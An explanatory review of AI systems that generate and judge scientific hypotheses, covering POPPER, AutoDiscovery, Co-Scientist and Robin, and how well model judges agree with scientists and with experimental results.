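| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70's activity correlate with that of genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the pathway's? | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants in ZAP70 go with differences in immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The third test produced no p-value, but the final product implies that the software counted it as a p-value of 1. The fourth test raised the product above 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

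When there is no real effect, each e-value averages at most 1 given the earlier results, so their product also averages at most 1. Because the product is never negative, it then has at most a one in ten chance of reaching 10. This error limit holds even though the software stops as soon as it has enough evidence.

Huang and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. But each test can refute only the null hypothesis that there is no effect. The worst test result for the original hypothesis only halves the product, so POPPER can fail to support a hypothesis but never refutes it.

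Huang and colleagues measured the error rate by shuffling the data so that no real relationships remained. With the error limit set at 10 per cent, POPPER accepted 8 to 10 per cent of hypotheses on the shuffled data across three sets of problems. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, accepted 17 to 31 per cent. On the original data, POPPER accepted 58 to 64 per cent of the hypotheses that the researchers treated as true.

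The guarantee also depends on the agents choosing relevant tests and analysing them correctly. Without the relevance check, the error rate on the interleukin-2 problems rose from 8 to 34 per cent. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 gave an error rate of 78 per cent. Shuffling also removes any misleading correlations in the original data, so these figures measure how often the system is misled by chance, but not how often it mistakes a correlation for a cause.

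POPPER limits the error rate for each hypothesis separately. If it tested 1,000 false hypotheses at the 10 per cent level, it could accept up to 100 of them on average. A Bonferroni correction would require the product of e-values to reach 10,000, far more than the 30.8 for ZAP70. Huang and colleagues leave limiting the share of false findings to future work.

### Searching for surprises

POPPER needs someone to supply a hypothesis. AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and its collaborators, starts with only a data set and looks for results that change a language model's expectations. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, ask the model n times whether a hypothesis is true, run an analysis, and ask n more times with the results in the prompt. If the model answers "true" k₁ times before and k₂ times after, its average belief is:

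before = (1 + k₁)/(2 + n)

after = (1 + k₁ + k₂)/(2 + 2n)

The result counts as a surprise if the model's average belief crosses 0.5. Suppose the model answers "true" eight times out of ten before the analysis and once out of ten afterwards. Its average belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45, so the result is a surprise. If it answered "true" three times afterwards, the result would not count, because the average would fall only to 0.55. Agarwal and colleagues measure the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

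AutoDiscovery arranges hypotheses in a tree, with each new one building on earlier results. It tests more hypotheses in branches that have produced surprises but keeps returning to branches it has explored less. In tests on 21 data sets, with 500 hypotheses for each, it found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods.

People with postgraduate training in science or engineering found 67 per cent of the results that AutoDiscovery identified as surprising to be surprising too. When the search instead rewarded results that the model called surprising, interesting or useful, people found 11 to 21 per cent of them surprising. But they rated AutoDiscovery's results as no more interesting or useful than those from the other searches.

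A surprise may also be a fluke. If all 500 hypotheses were false, about 25 would pass a test at the 5 per cent level, and the reward isn't adjusted for the number tried. A false hypothesis that the model correctly rates as unlikely earns the full reward if a chance result changes the model's answers. In most of the surprises, though, the model had predicted an effect that the analysis did not support. Some of those effects may be real but too weak to detect in the data.

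Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes ten projects in which University of Washington students used AutoDiscovery in spring 2026. One group found a correlation suggesting that the tests used to monitor lithium batteries may wear the batteries out, but confirming this would take a controlled experiment. Another group found a pattern that separated working designs for light-sensitive proteins from failed ones, and it held for every design the group had tested in the laboratory.

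The results were much worse for 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor designs. About half of the hypotheses were illogical and none was worth pursuing. The students blamed the simulated data, because AutoDiscovery measures surprise against the model's predictions about the real world. Real reactor measurements produced about 15 possible leads.

### Data with planted answers

With real data, nobody knows how many true hypotheses a system has missed. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) therefore generated 15 artificial data sets, each with 53 to 65 visible variables and at least a million rows, and planted a total of 351 effects in them. A typical hypothesis might be that customers who last bought something more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave. Software checked each proposal by changing the relevant variables in the hidden model that had generated the data, so correlation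 alone did not count.

The paper also introduced HypAgent, which proposes several directions, uses a sample of the data to pick the most promising one, and refines it on the full data. It then subtracts whatever the accepted hypothesis explains, so that the search does not keep returning to the same strong effects. The table shows each system's precision and its recall, which is the share of planted effects it found.

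| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| AutoDiscovery | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Language model that cannot run code | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Search for correlations | 0.00 | 0.01 |

HypAgent missed 172 effects. It got the form of the relationship wrong for 87 of them, for example by missing a threshold, and the size wrong for 32. It failed to identify the relevant variable for only 53. Refinement was the most important step. Without it, precision fell to 0.16 and recall to 0.15.

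AutoDiscovery was at a disadvantage because it looks for surprising effects, and many of the planted ones were not surprising. The test may also have favoured plausible guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the planted effects, and every system that used a language model ran on a related one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This could help explain how a model that could not run code found a third of the planted effects.

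Plausible guesses often fail when the data come from a world with unfamiliar laws. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave a Claude Code agent measurements from simulated worlds, some with altered physics. In one, gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.3 instead of 2. Chauhan checked whether the agent's law predicted new measurements and, separately, whether it had the right form. In 20 trials with altered laws, eight of the agent's laws predicted well, five had the right form, and two met both standards.

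With gravity, the agent recovered the altered exponent in four of five trials, but only one of its five laws predicted long orbits accurately. Small errors in the laws' other numbers may have built up over many orbits. With drag, all five laws predicted well, but only one had the right form. In one drag trial, the agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It still chose the familiar exponent of 1 because that was simpler, and the resulting predictions were accurate enough to pass.

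These results show that an agent can abandon a familiar law and that it sometimes keeps one despite its own analysis. They do not show how much familiarity matters, because Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, and only two of those used familiar laws. The drag trials also show a limit of testing on existing data. If two laws make nearly the same predictions for the available measurements, unused data of the same kind will not distinguish them. That requires new measurements under conditions where the predictions differ.

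## What happens when only a laboratory can test them?

A laboratory can create conditions that no existing data set covers, but it can test only a few candidates. Some of the best-known laboratory results come from testing hypotheses from Co-Scientist, a Google system that ranks them in an Elo tournament.

### From a ranked list to living cells

Acute myeloid leukaemia is an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Gottweis and colleagues had experts review 30 of Co-Scientist's top-ranked proposals for treating it with existing drugs. The experts chose five, and three of those inhibited leukaemia cells. The table includes the system's other drug tests.

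| Proposals | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia: drugs that experts chose from 30 top-ranked candidates | 5 drugs | 3 inhibited the cells |
| Leukaemia: further drugs proposed as new uses | 3 drugs | 1 inhibited the cells |
| Leukaemia: drug combinations | 7 combinations | Mixed |
| Liver fibrosis | Drugs against 3 targets | Drugs against 2 targets had an effect |

KIRA6, the one success among the new uses, also affected a control line of non-leukaemia cells at higher doses. Many chemicals kill cancer cells in a dish if the dose is high enough, so a useful drug has to work at doses that spare other cells. The usual measure of a drug's strength is its IC50, the concentration that halves the cells' activity. In the simplest model, a concentration c reduces activity by a share c/(c + IC50). Suppose the IC50 is 100 units for leukaemia cells and 1,000 for other cells. A concentration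 of 300 units then inhibits the leukaemia cells by 75 per cent and the others by 23 per cent. At 3,000 units, the drug inhibits them by 97 and 75 per cent, so it loses most of its advantage.

Drug combinations have to pass a further test, because two drugs that each kill some cells will usually kill more together. If one kills 40 per cent of the cells, the other kills 50 per cent and they act independently, the pair should kill 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 per cent. Only a larger effect suggests that the drugs reinforce each other.

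How impressive three successes out of five are depends on how often other drugs would have worked. If half of all plausible drugs inhibit these cells, five random picks will include at least three successes half the time. If only one in ten does, that will happen less than 1 per cent of the time. Gottweis and colleagues did not test low-ranked drugs alongside the chosen five, so the experiment does not rule out either possibility.

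### Scarring in miniature livers

Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter a gene's activity without altering its DNA sequence, contribute to the disease. The system suggested testing drugs against three kinds of protein: HDACs, which make cells pack their DNA more tightly; DNMT1, which attaches chemical tags to DNA; and BRD4, which helps cells read certain genes.

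The researchers grew organoids, tiny three-dimensional tissues, from human stem cells engineered to glow when a gene for collagen, the main material of scars, was active. They added TGFβ, a molecule that triggers scarring (fibrosis), alone or with a drug. Software measured the glow to track fibrosis and counted cell nuclei to detect toxic effects.

Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs, prevented fibrosis at a dose that did not harm the organoids, and so did all three BRD4 inhibitors. The DNMT1 inhibitor failed and was toxic. Four of the five drugs therefore worked, but three of those four tested the same idea, that blocking BRD4 prevents fibrosis, so counting by target gives two successes out of three. Three drugs that had reduced fibrosis in the group's earlier work did so again, which is good evidence that the experiment could detect a real effect.

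For comparison, the senior author, Gary Peltz, chose two other targets from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4. Dolan (2025) reports in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that Peltz picked them because they had more published support. For example, EZH2 inhibitors had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. Neither of the drugs aimed at these targets worked in the organoids.

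The comparison is useful but too small to show that the system chooses better than a scientist. If two of five targets work, a system that picks three at random will include both 30 per cent of the time. The comparison also depends on one person's two choices.

The evidence about why the drugs worked is mixed. Vorinostat prevented 91 per cent of the changes that TGFβ caused in how cells pack their DNA, which fits the system's epigenomic hypothesis. But a drug that blocks p38, part of a signalling pathway that TGFβ activates, prevented 94 per cent of them. Some of the reduction in these changes could therefore be a result of less scarring rather than its cause.

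Vorinostat was also more a neglected idea than a new one. Dolan reports that Peltz found over 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis in PubMed, of which only seven mentioned the drug and two had studied it directly. Guan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. Peltz had also narrowed the system's search with a carefully prepared prompt that specified both epigenomic effects and the organoids.

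The organoids contain no immune cells, which matter in many liver diseases. The researchers also added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so they showed that it could prevent scarring but not that it could reverse existing scarring. Patients usually need reversal, which Peltz's team is now studying. Guan and colleagues note that many earlier drugs looked promising before clinical trials and then proved unsafe or ineffective.

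### A question with an unpublished answer

Researchers can also test a system on a question whose answer they have found but not published. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London did this with cf-PICIs, stretches of bacterial DNA that spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that injects it into a cell. Most phages infect only one species or strain, but identical cf-PICIs occur in many species.

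After about ten years of work, the team had an explanation. The cf-PICIs build their own heads and leave the cell without tails. The heads then attach to tails from many different phages, and the type of tail determines which bacteria the cf-PICIs can enter.

The team gave Co-Scientist the question, and two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses. The top one proposed that the heads could interact with a wide range of phage tails. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) say this hypothesis matched the experimental finding and that some of the five opened new lines of research. According to Dolan, other language models the team tried did not produce the right answer.

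Penadés was surprised and emailed Google to ask whether it had access to the unpublished research. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that Google said it did not. BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* also described the hypothesis as unique to the team and unpublished.

However, much of the answer had already been published. A 2023 paper from Penadés's own group in *Cell Host & Microbe* reported that cf-PICIs make their own heads and steal phage tails. *New Scientist* pointed out in March 2025 that Co-Scientist had received this paper. In 2023 the researchers thought a cf-PICI could use only tails from a phage in the same cell. The missing step was that the heads could pick up tails outside the cell, including tails from phages that infect other species.

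Penadés replied that all the pieces were in print, but in different places, and that the system had put them together. That is a reasonable defence of the result as a synthesis. Experts who knew the 2023 paper had not immediately made the connection, perhaps because they took its apparent limit for granted. But a system that failed to account for the limit could have reached the same hypothesis, and the test can't distinguish that kind of luck from insight.

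Comparing two days with ten years is also misleading, because the ten years included the experiments that established the answer. The researchers told Live Science that they would still have needed experiments, though an earlier hypothesis could have saved years of work. The case is only one success for the judge, and ranking five hypotheses at random would put the right one first one time in five.

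### Robin: using results to make new proposals

Robin, the drug-discovery system from FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to suggest what to test next. It has two agents that search the literature, Crow and Falcon, and one that analyses data, Finch. A round works as follows:

1. Robin uses the literature to propose ways of treating a disease and cell experiments that could test them.
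2. It proposes drugs for the chosen approach and has Falcon write a report on each.
3. It ranks the drugs by comparing them in pairs.
4. People carry out the experiments.
5. Finch analyses the data several times independently, and Robin combines the analyses into a consensus.
6. Robin uses the conclusions to propose further drugs or experiments.

The published study was about dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed increasing phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye. These cells clear away worn-out fragments of the light-sensing cells by phagocytosis, which means swallowing and digesting them.

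An early success was Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin later proposed ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma, and it also increased phagocytosis. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists a second hit, KL001. Robin also suggested measuring gene activity in treated cells, and Finch found that the gene ABCA1 was more active. ABCA1 makes a pump that removes fats from cells, so it may help explain the effect and could itself be a drug target.

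The move from Y-27632 to ripasudil is a good example of learning from an experiment, but it is weak evidence that the judge ranks untested ideas well. Once one ROCK inhibitor has worked, a second is likely to work too, whatever the ranking method. A stricter test would compare Robin's second-round choices with drugs that a chemist picked after seeing the same first-round results.

Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts working on the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions. Their agreement makes an error in the analysis less likely, but it could not reveal a fault in the experiment. *Robin* also describes validation in primary human retinal cells, which come directly from human tissue and usually resemble cells in the body more closely than long-established cell lines do.

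FutureHouse's *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* says the system can propose treatments for any human disease and validate them before clinical trials. The experiments cover only one disease, and getting cells to swallow more debris is far from proof that a treatment will save a patient's sight. Robin's developers say the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Co-Scientist's developers say the same of their leukaemia drugs.

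### Connecting the system to laboratory equipment

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes how a large Google team extended Co-Scientist from proposing hypotheses to helping with experiments and writing papers. The team tried the extended system in several fields.

In materials science, the system worked with a partly automated reactor that grows thin materials from gases. The system designed a safe way to make an MXene, a material made of very thin sheets of metal and carbon. The reactor produced a layered material that resembled the intended one in important ways, but further experiments are needed to confirm its atomic structure. Within minutes, the system also adapted recipes for three semiconductors, MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂, to the laboratory's equipment. Researchers grew a single layer of each on the first attempt.

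First-attempt success is valuable when each attempt takes a day of laboratory time. But researchers had already grown all three materials many times and published recipes for them. To measure the system's contribution, the team would need to know how often an experienced person adapting the same recipes succeeds on the first attempt.

The biological test is easier to interpret. The system received a few images of engineered *E. coli*, which spread in different patterns depending on the dose of a chemical called IPTG. It predicted the patterns across a range of doses, and its predictions matched unpublished measurements. Such predictions can be clearly wrong, and the system could not have copied the measurements from a published paper.

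Schmidgall also reports a double-blind study in which 30 experts wrote 450 reviews of papers the system had produced from start to finish. Modules designed to improve reliability reduced invented content and plagiarism. The study tested how well the system wrote papers, not how well it chose experiments, but the same kind of blind comparison would be useful in the laboratory.

A system with automated equipment does not necessarily choose informative experiments. Coscientist, a 2023 system unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist, used GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments and run them on robotic equipment. ChemCrow gave a language model a set of chemistry tools. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that such systems do not track the probability of competing explanations or choose the experiments that would reveal the most about them. Adam, the yeast robot from the 2000s, did both.

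Sometimes the best experiment separates groups of hypotheses instead of directly testing the top-ranked one. Suppose the judge in the zinc example ranks three hypotheses, each about a different pump, above the enzyme hypothesis. Testing the list in order would mean deleting three pump genes, one after another. Measuring whether the bacteria destroy the drug would separate all three pump hypotheses from the enzyme hypothesis in one experiment. Scoring each hypothesis separately gives no basis for suggesting that experiment.

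Zitnik and colleagues say the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still "often anecdotal". They propose that AI systems keep a record linking every result to the hypothesis that produced it. The record would need to include failures, because readers cannot tell from successes alone how often a system is right.

### The missing control group

None of these experiments isolates the judge's contribution. A drug may succeed because the proposer was good, the judge was good, the experts chose well or many drugs can pass the cell test. In the leukaemia study, three of the five drugs that experts chose from the 30 top-ranked ones inhibited the cells. This could have happened even if only six of the 30 worked, as long as the experts recognised three of them. The experts might have done equally well with 30 drugs drawn at random from the original pool.

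A controlled trial could separate these explanations:

1. The system generates a pool of candidates, removes near-duplicates and ranks the rest. The researchers save the ranking before any tests begin.
2. Software draws three groups of equal size, one from the top of the ranking, one from the bottom and one at random from the whole pool.
3. Someone outside the laboratory replaces the candidates' names with codes and shuffles them together.
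4. The laboratory tests every candidate in the same way, using doses and a definition of success that it has fixed in advance.
5. The researchers reveal the groups only after recording all the results, then publish the failures along with the successes.

The random group matters most because it shows what the laboratory would have found without a judge. If 24 per cent of top-ranked candidates succeed and 5 per cent of random ones do, the ranking has raised the success rate almost fivefold. If both groups succeed equally often, the ranking has added nothing, even if many of the drugs work.

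Testing the low-ranked group shows what the judge discards. If those candidates succeed as often as random ones, the judge may identify a few excellent ideas but cannot identify bad ones. Comparing only the top and bottom groups would exaggerate the judge's benefit, because a laboratory without a judge would not deliberately test the worst candidates.

A fourth group could measure the experts' contribution. The experts would choose candidates from a shuffled list without seeing the ranks, because a high rank could influence them even if it carried no information. The laboratory would then compare their choices with the judge's.

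Such a trial needs far more than five drugs. If the true success rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of candidates needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The first row of the table uses the success rates from the zinc example.

| Random candidates that succeed | Top-ranked candidates that succeed | Approximate number needed per group |
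|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 50 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 20% | 60% | 20 |
| 40% | 60% | 95 |

Most laboratories could not reach these numbers with experiments that take months. Drug tests on cells are more practical. Guan and colleagues imaged 16,333 organoids to study 25 drugs. That many organoids would be enough for a trial of 150 drugs, in three groups of 50, with more than 100 organoids per drug.

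Laboratories could also share the work. Google DeepMind says that researchers from more than 100 institutions helped to develop Co-Scientist. If 100 laboratories each tested one top-ranked and one random candidate for their own question, without knowing which was which, there would be results for 100 candidates of each kind. Each laboratory would test both candidates under the same conditions, so differences between laboratories would not favour either kind.

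## Do model judges agree with scientists and with results?

Controlled laboratory trials of a model judge's ranking are expensive, so researchers usually compare the judge's scores with scientists' ratings of the same ideas or with the results of past experiments instead. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions about a judge, because scientists are often wrong about which ideas will work.

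### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a laboratory has tested 100 hypotheses and found 20 true. Judge A had given every hypothesis a 20 per cent chance. Judge B had given the 20 true ones 90 per cent each and the 80 false ones 70 per cent each. Judge A is perfectly calibrated, since 20 per cent of the hypotheses it rated at 20 per cent were true, but its scores don't help the laboratory choose between them. Judge B discriminates perfectly, since it ranks every true hypothesis above every false one, but its probabilities are far too high on average.

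The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a judge that always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Grouping the claims by stated probability splits the score into three parts:

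Brier score = calibration error − separation + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that were true. Separation is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share, and here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

| Judge | Calibration error | Separation | Uncertainty | Brier score |
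|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.394 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.394 |

Judge A has the better Brier score, but a laboratory that can afford 20 experiments would want Judge B. Once the outcomes are known, software can also easily correct Judge B's scores by replacing 90 per cent with 100 and 70 per cent with 0, whereas no relabelling would make Judge A useful. Calibration matters more when a laboratory must decide whether an experiment is worth its cost, because Judge B's raw scores make 80 false hypotheses look promising.

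Model judges usually give research ideas marks on a scale instead of probabilities, so researchers measure how close those marks are to human ones. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had human reviewers and four models give marks out of five to 70 one-page proposals from student teams, then rank the proposals that addressed the same question. The table compares each judge with the average of the human panel.

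| Judge | Average distance from the panel's marks | Rank correlation with the panel's marks | Picked the panel's best proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual human reviewer | 0.57 | 0.58 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | 0.28 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.39 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 60% |

GPT-4.1's marks were closer to the panel's than a typical reviewer's were, but its ranking of the proposals agreed less with the panel's. Qwen resembled Judge A. Its marks were about as close to the panel's as a reviewer's, but its ranking of proposals on the same question was almost unrelated to the panel's. Claude Sonnet's marks averaged 0.83 points below the panel's but still had the highest correlation with them of the four models. The human row slightly overstates how well reviewers agree with the panel, because the panel's average includes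 each reviewer's own marks.

GPT-4.1 also scored proposals from teams that had worked with an AI system 0.13 points higher than those from all-human teams, while the human panel's averages for the two groups were identical. The evidence for this bias is weak because the gap between GPT-4.1 and the panel narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two kinds of team had worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases.

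### The survey of 6,749 scientists

The largest comparison with experts comes from *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the survey that also found models unwilling to propose null hypotheses. The researchers invited scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology or medicine, to rate ideas based on their own papers. A language model extracted the puzzle and background from each paper, and software discarded any extract that revealed the paper's hypothesis. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from the remaining extracts, and each scientist received five clearly different ones.

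The 6,749 scientists gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. Three model judges rated the same ideas with the same instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. Deep Research agreed most with the scientists, but no judge's correlation with them exceeded 0.35 on any dimension.

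The judges' scores bunched in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. Prompting them to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. Telling a judge about the scientist's own ideas usually helped a little, but it made Deep Research less accurate on novelty when the papers it found conflicted with the scientist's viewpoint.

A correlation is easier to picture as the share of random pairs that a judge puts in the right order. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, that share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or 61 per cent when r is 0.35. But a generate-and-judge system has to choose among ideas about one problem, so Bao and colleagues also tested judges on 5,000 pairs of ideas rated by the same scientist. The standard measures of novelty, including unusual word sequences, distance between embeddings and existing reward models, all performed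 near chance. The table shows how often, in per cent, judges picked the idea that the scientist had rated higher.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43 | 41 | 55 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, the best existing reward model | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| Reward model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64 | 62 | 67 |

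Deep Research often gave both ideas almost the same score, so ties may explain why it fell below 50 per cent.

The last two rows show what training on the survey's ratings can achieve. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusted so that a larger difference in a scientist's ratings required a larger difference in the model's scores. They used only pairs of neighbouring ideas in each scientist's ranking of five. When they included every pair, the model got about 90 per cent of the training pairs right but fewer than 60 per cent of new ones, a sign that it had memorised the training pairs instead of learning general preferences.

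For a human benchmark, the team used 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed 61.0 per cent of the time. The trained models did slightly better, but the comparison is loose because the reviewers judged finished papers, while the reward model predicted one person's preferences between short hypotheses. A fairer benchmark would be how often a second biologist agrees with the first about the survey's ideas, but the survey did not collect such ratings.

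### Agreeing with experts more than they agree with each other

Some smaller studies are more favourable to model judges. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models and agent systems the titles and abstracts of the work cited in a published paper, and asked each for a new method. In more than 6,000 blind comparisons, 105 computer scientists chose between two proposals. Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the experts' overall preference 72.6 per cent of the time. The other 13 model judges matched it between 59.5 and 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent for random guessing. The judges agreed with the experts least on feasibility, where only three scored above 60 per cent.

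A good proposer was not necessarily a good judge. GPT-5.1 wrote the proposals that experts rated highest but ranked ninth among the 14 judges. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best judge, but its proposals ranked tenth among those from 24 systems.

The experts agreed with one another on overall quality only 56.8 per cent of the time, well below Gemini's 72.6 per cent, but a judge can exceed the experts' figure just by picking the proposal that most experts prefer. Suppose each expert independently picks the more popular proposal 70 per cent of the time. Two experts then agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks the popular proposal agrees with each of them 70 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, if experts agree with one another 56.8 per cent of the time, a judge could agree with them on at most about 68 per cent of pairs. Gemini's score is above that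 limit, which suggests that the two percentages were calculated from different pairs or with different rules for ties, so they do not show by how much Gemini beats an individual expert.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) also reports that a model judge agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. Fifty people with graduate training compared ten pairs of completed research reports, with five people assigned to each pair, and the judge agreed with the majority on eight pairs. Random guessing would match the majority on at least eight pairs about 5 per cent of the time.

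In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The scores of the three best model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, and *IdeaScientist* concludes that model judges are a reasonable substitute for experts. But averaging two experts' scores reduces noise, which raises the judges' correlations. A third expert who agrees with each of them as much as they agree with each other should have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average. The model judges fell slightly short of this, although 50 proposals are too few to be sure of such a small difference.

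These studies compared proposals from systems of very different quality. The scientists in the survey compared ideas that models had written about one puzzle, which is closer to the task in a generate-and-judge system and probably harder.

### When judges disagree with each other

Two leading models can rank the same systems in opposite orders on one criterion even when their overall rankings agree. In tests of Ma and colleagues' debate system, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the system's proposals clearer than those of AI Scientist-v2, an earlier idea generator, in 77 per cent of comparisons, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 34 per cent.

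On the ten topics that people also judged, the two models gave the same verdict 82 per cent of the time. Each model matched the human verdicts about 64 per cent of the time, while the two human researchers matched each other only 44 per cent. Most disagreements involving people arose because one side declared a tie. People and models chose opposite winners in only 7 to 10 per cent of cases. The high agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right, since model judges tend to make the same errors.

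In *Before the Action*, two judges disagreed on about a third of matches but produced nearly the same ranking of 16 models, because each model's rating drew on many matches and random errors averaged out. A hypothesis in a tournament may play only a few matches. If a judge favours the better of two hypotheses two times in three, the better one wins a majority of three matches 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 matches almost always. Agreement on a ranking of models therefore does not show that a judge can reliably rank individual hypotheses.

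A tournament can also reward execution more than the idea. In the APE project at the University of Zurich, AI systems write complete economics papers and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite compares them in pairs. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) scored the idea and the execution of 912 of these papers, plus 41 from leading journals. A paper's place in the tournament correlated at 0.40 with its execution score and 0.22 with its idea score. The same Gemini model scored execution and judged the tournament, which probably inflated the first correlation. Favoring execution is reasonable when judging a finished paper, but it makes the tournament a poor guide to which ideas are worth pursuing.

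Li's idea scores came from two models trained to predict the prestige of the journal that would publish an idea. Their rankings of the papers agreed strongly, but one model gave the AI-written papers an average probability of 31 per cent of being exceptional, and the other gave them 2 per cent. At least one model must be badly calibrated, even if both are good at telling stronger papers from weaker ones.

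### What happens when people carry out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether ideas that experts rate highly lead to better research. The study randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an idea from a human expert or one from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Other experts then reviewed the code and the resulting short papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of ten.

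| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every criterion beforehand and lower on every criterion afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more, which shows that the AI ideas' original lead was misleading. The study does not show that the human ideas were better, because the final differences were not significant when each idea counted once.

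Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. The reviewers' comments help explain this. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they could see its actual performance and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six AI ideas were tested without a planned study with human raters because it would have been too expensive, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

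Human experts gave the first set of scores, so a model judge that reproduced them perfectly would have made the same mistake. The study covered only ideas for prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer systems may propose ideas that hold up better.

### Predicting which idea will work

A judge can also learn directly from experimental results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, with results showing which did better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search papers published before June 2024. On 1,585 newer pairs, it picked the better method 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for GPT-4.1 without the training.

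Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than guessing, but the models may have had some ability that inconsistent answers concealed. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to be right both times to get credit. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25 per cent, while one with a consistent but uninformed preference would score 50 per cent.

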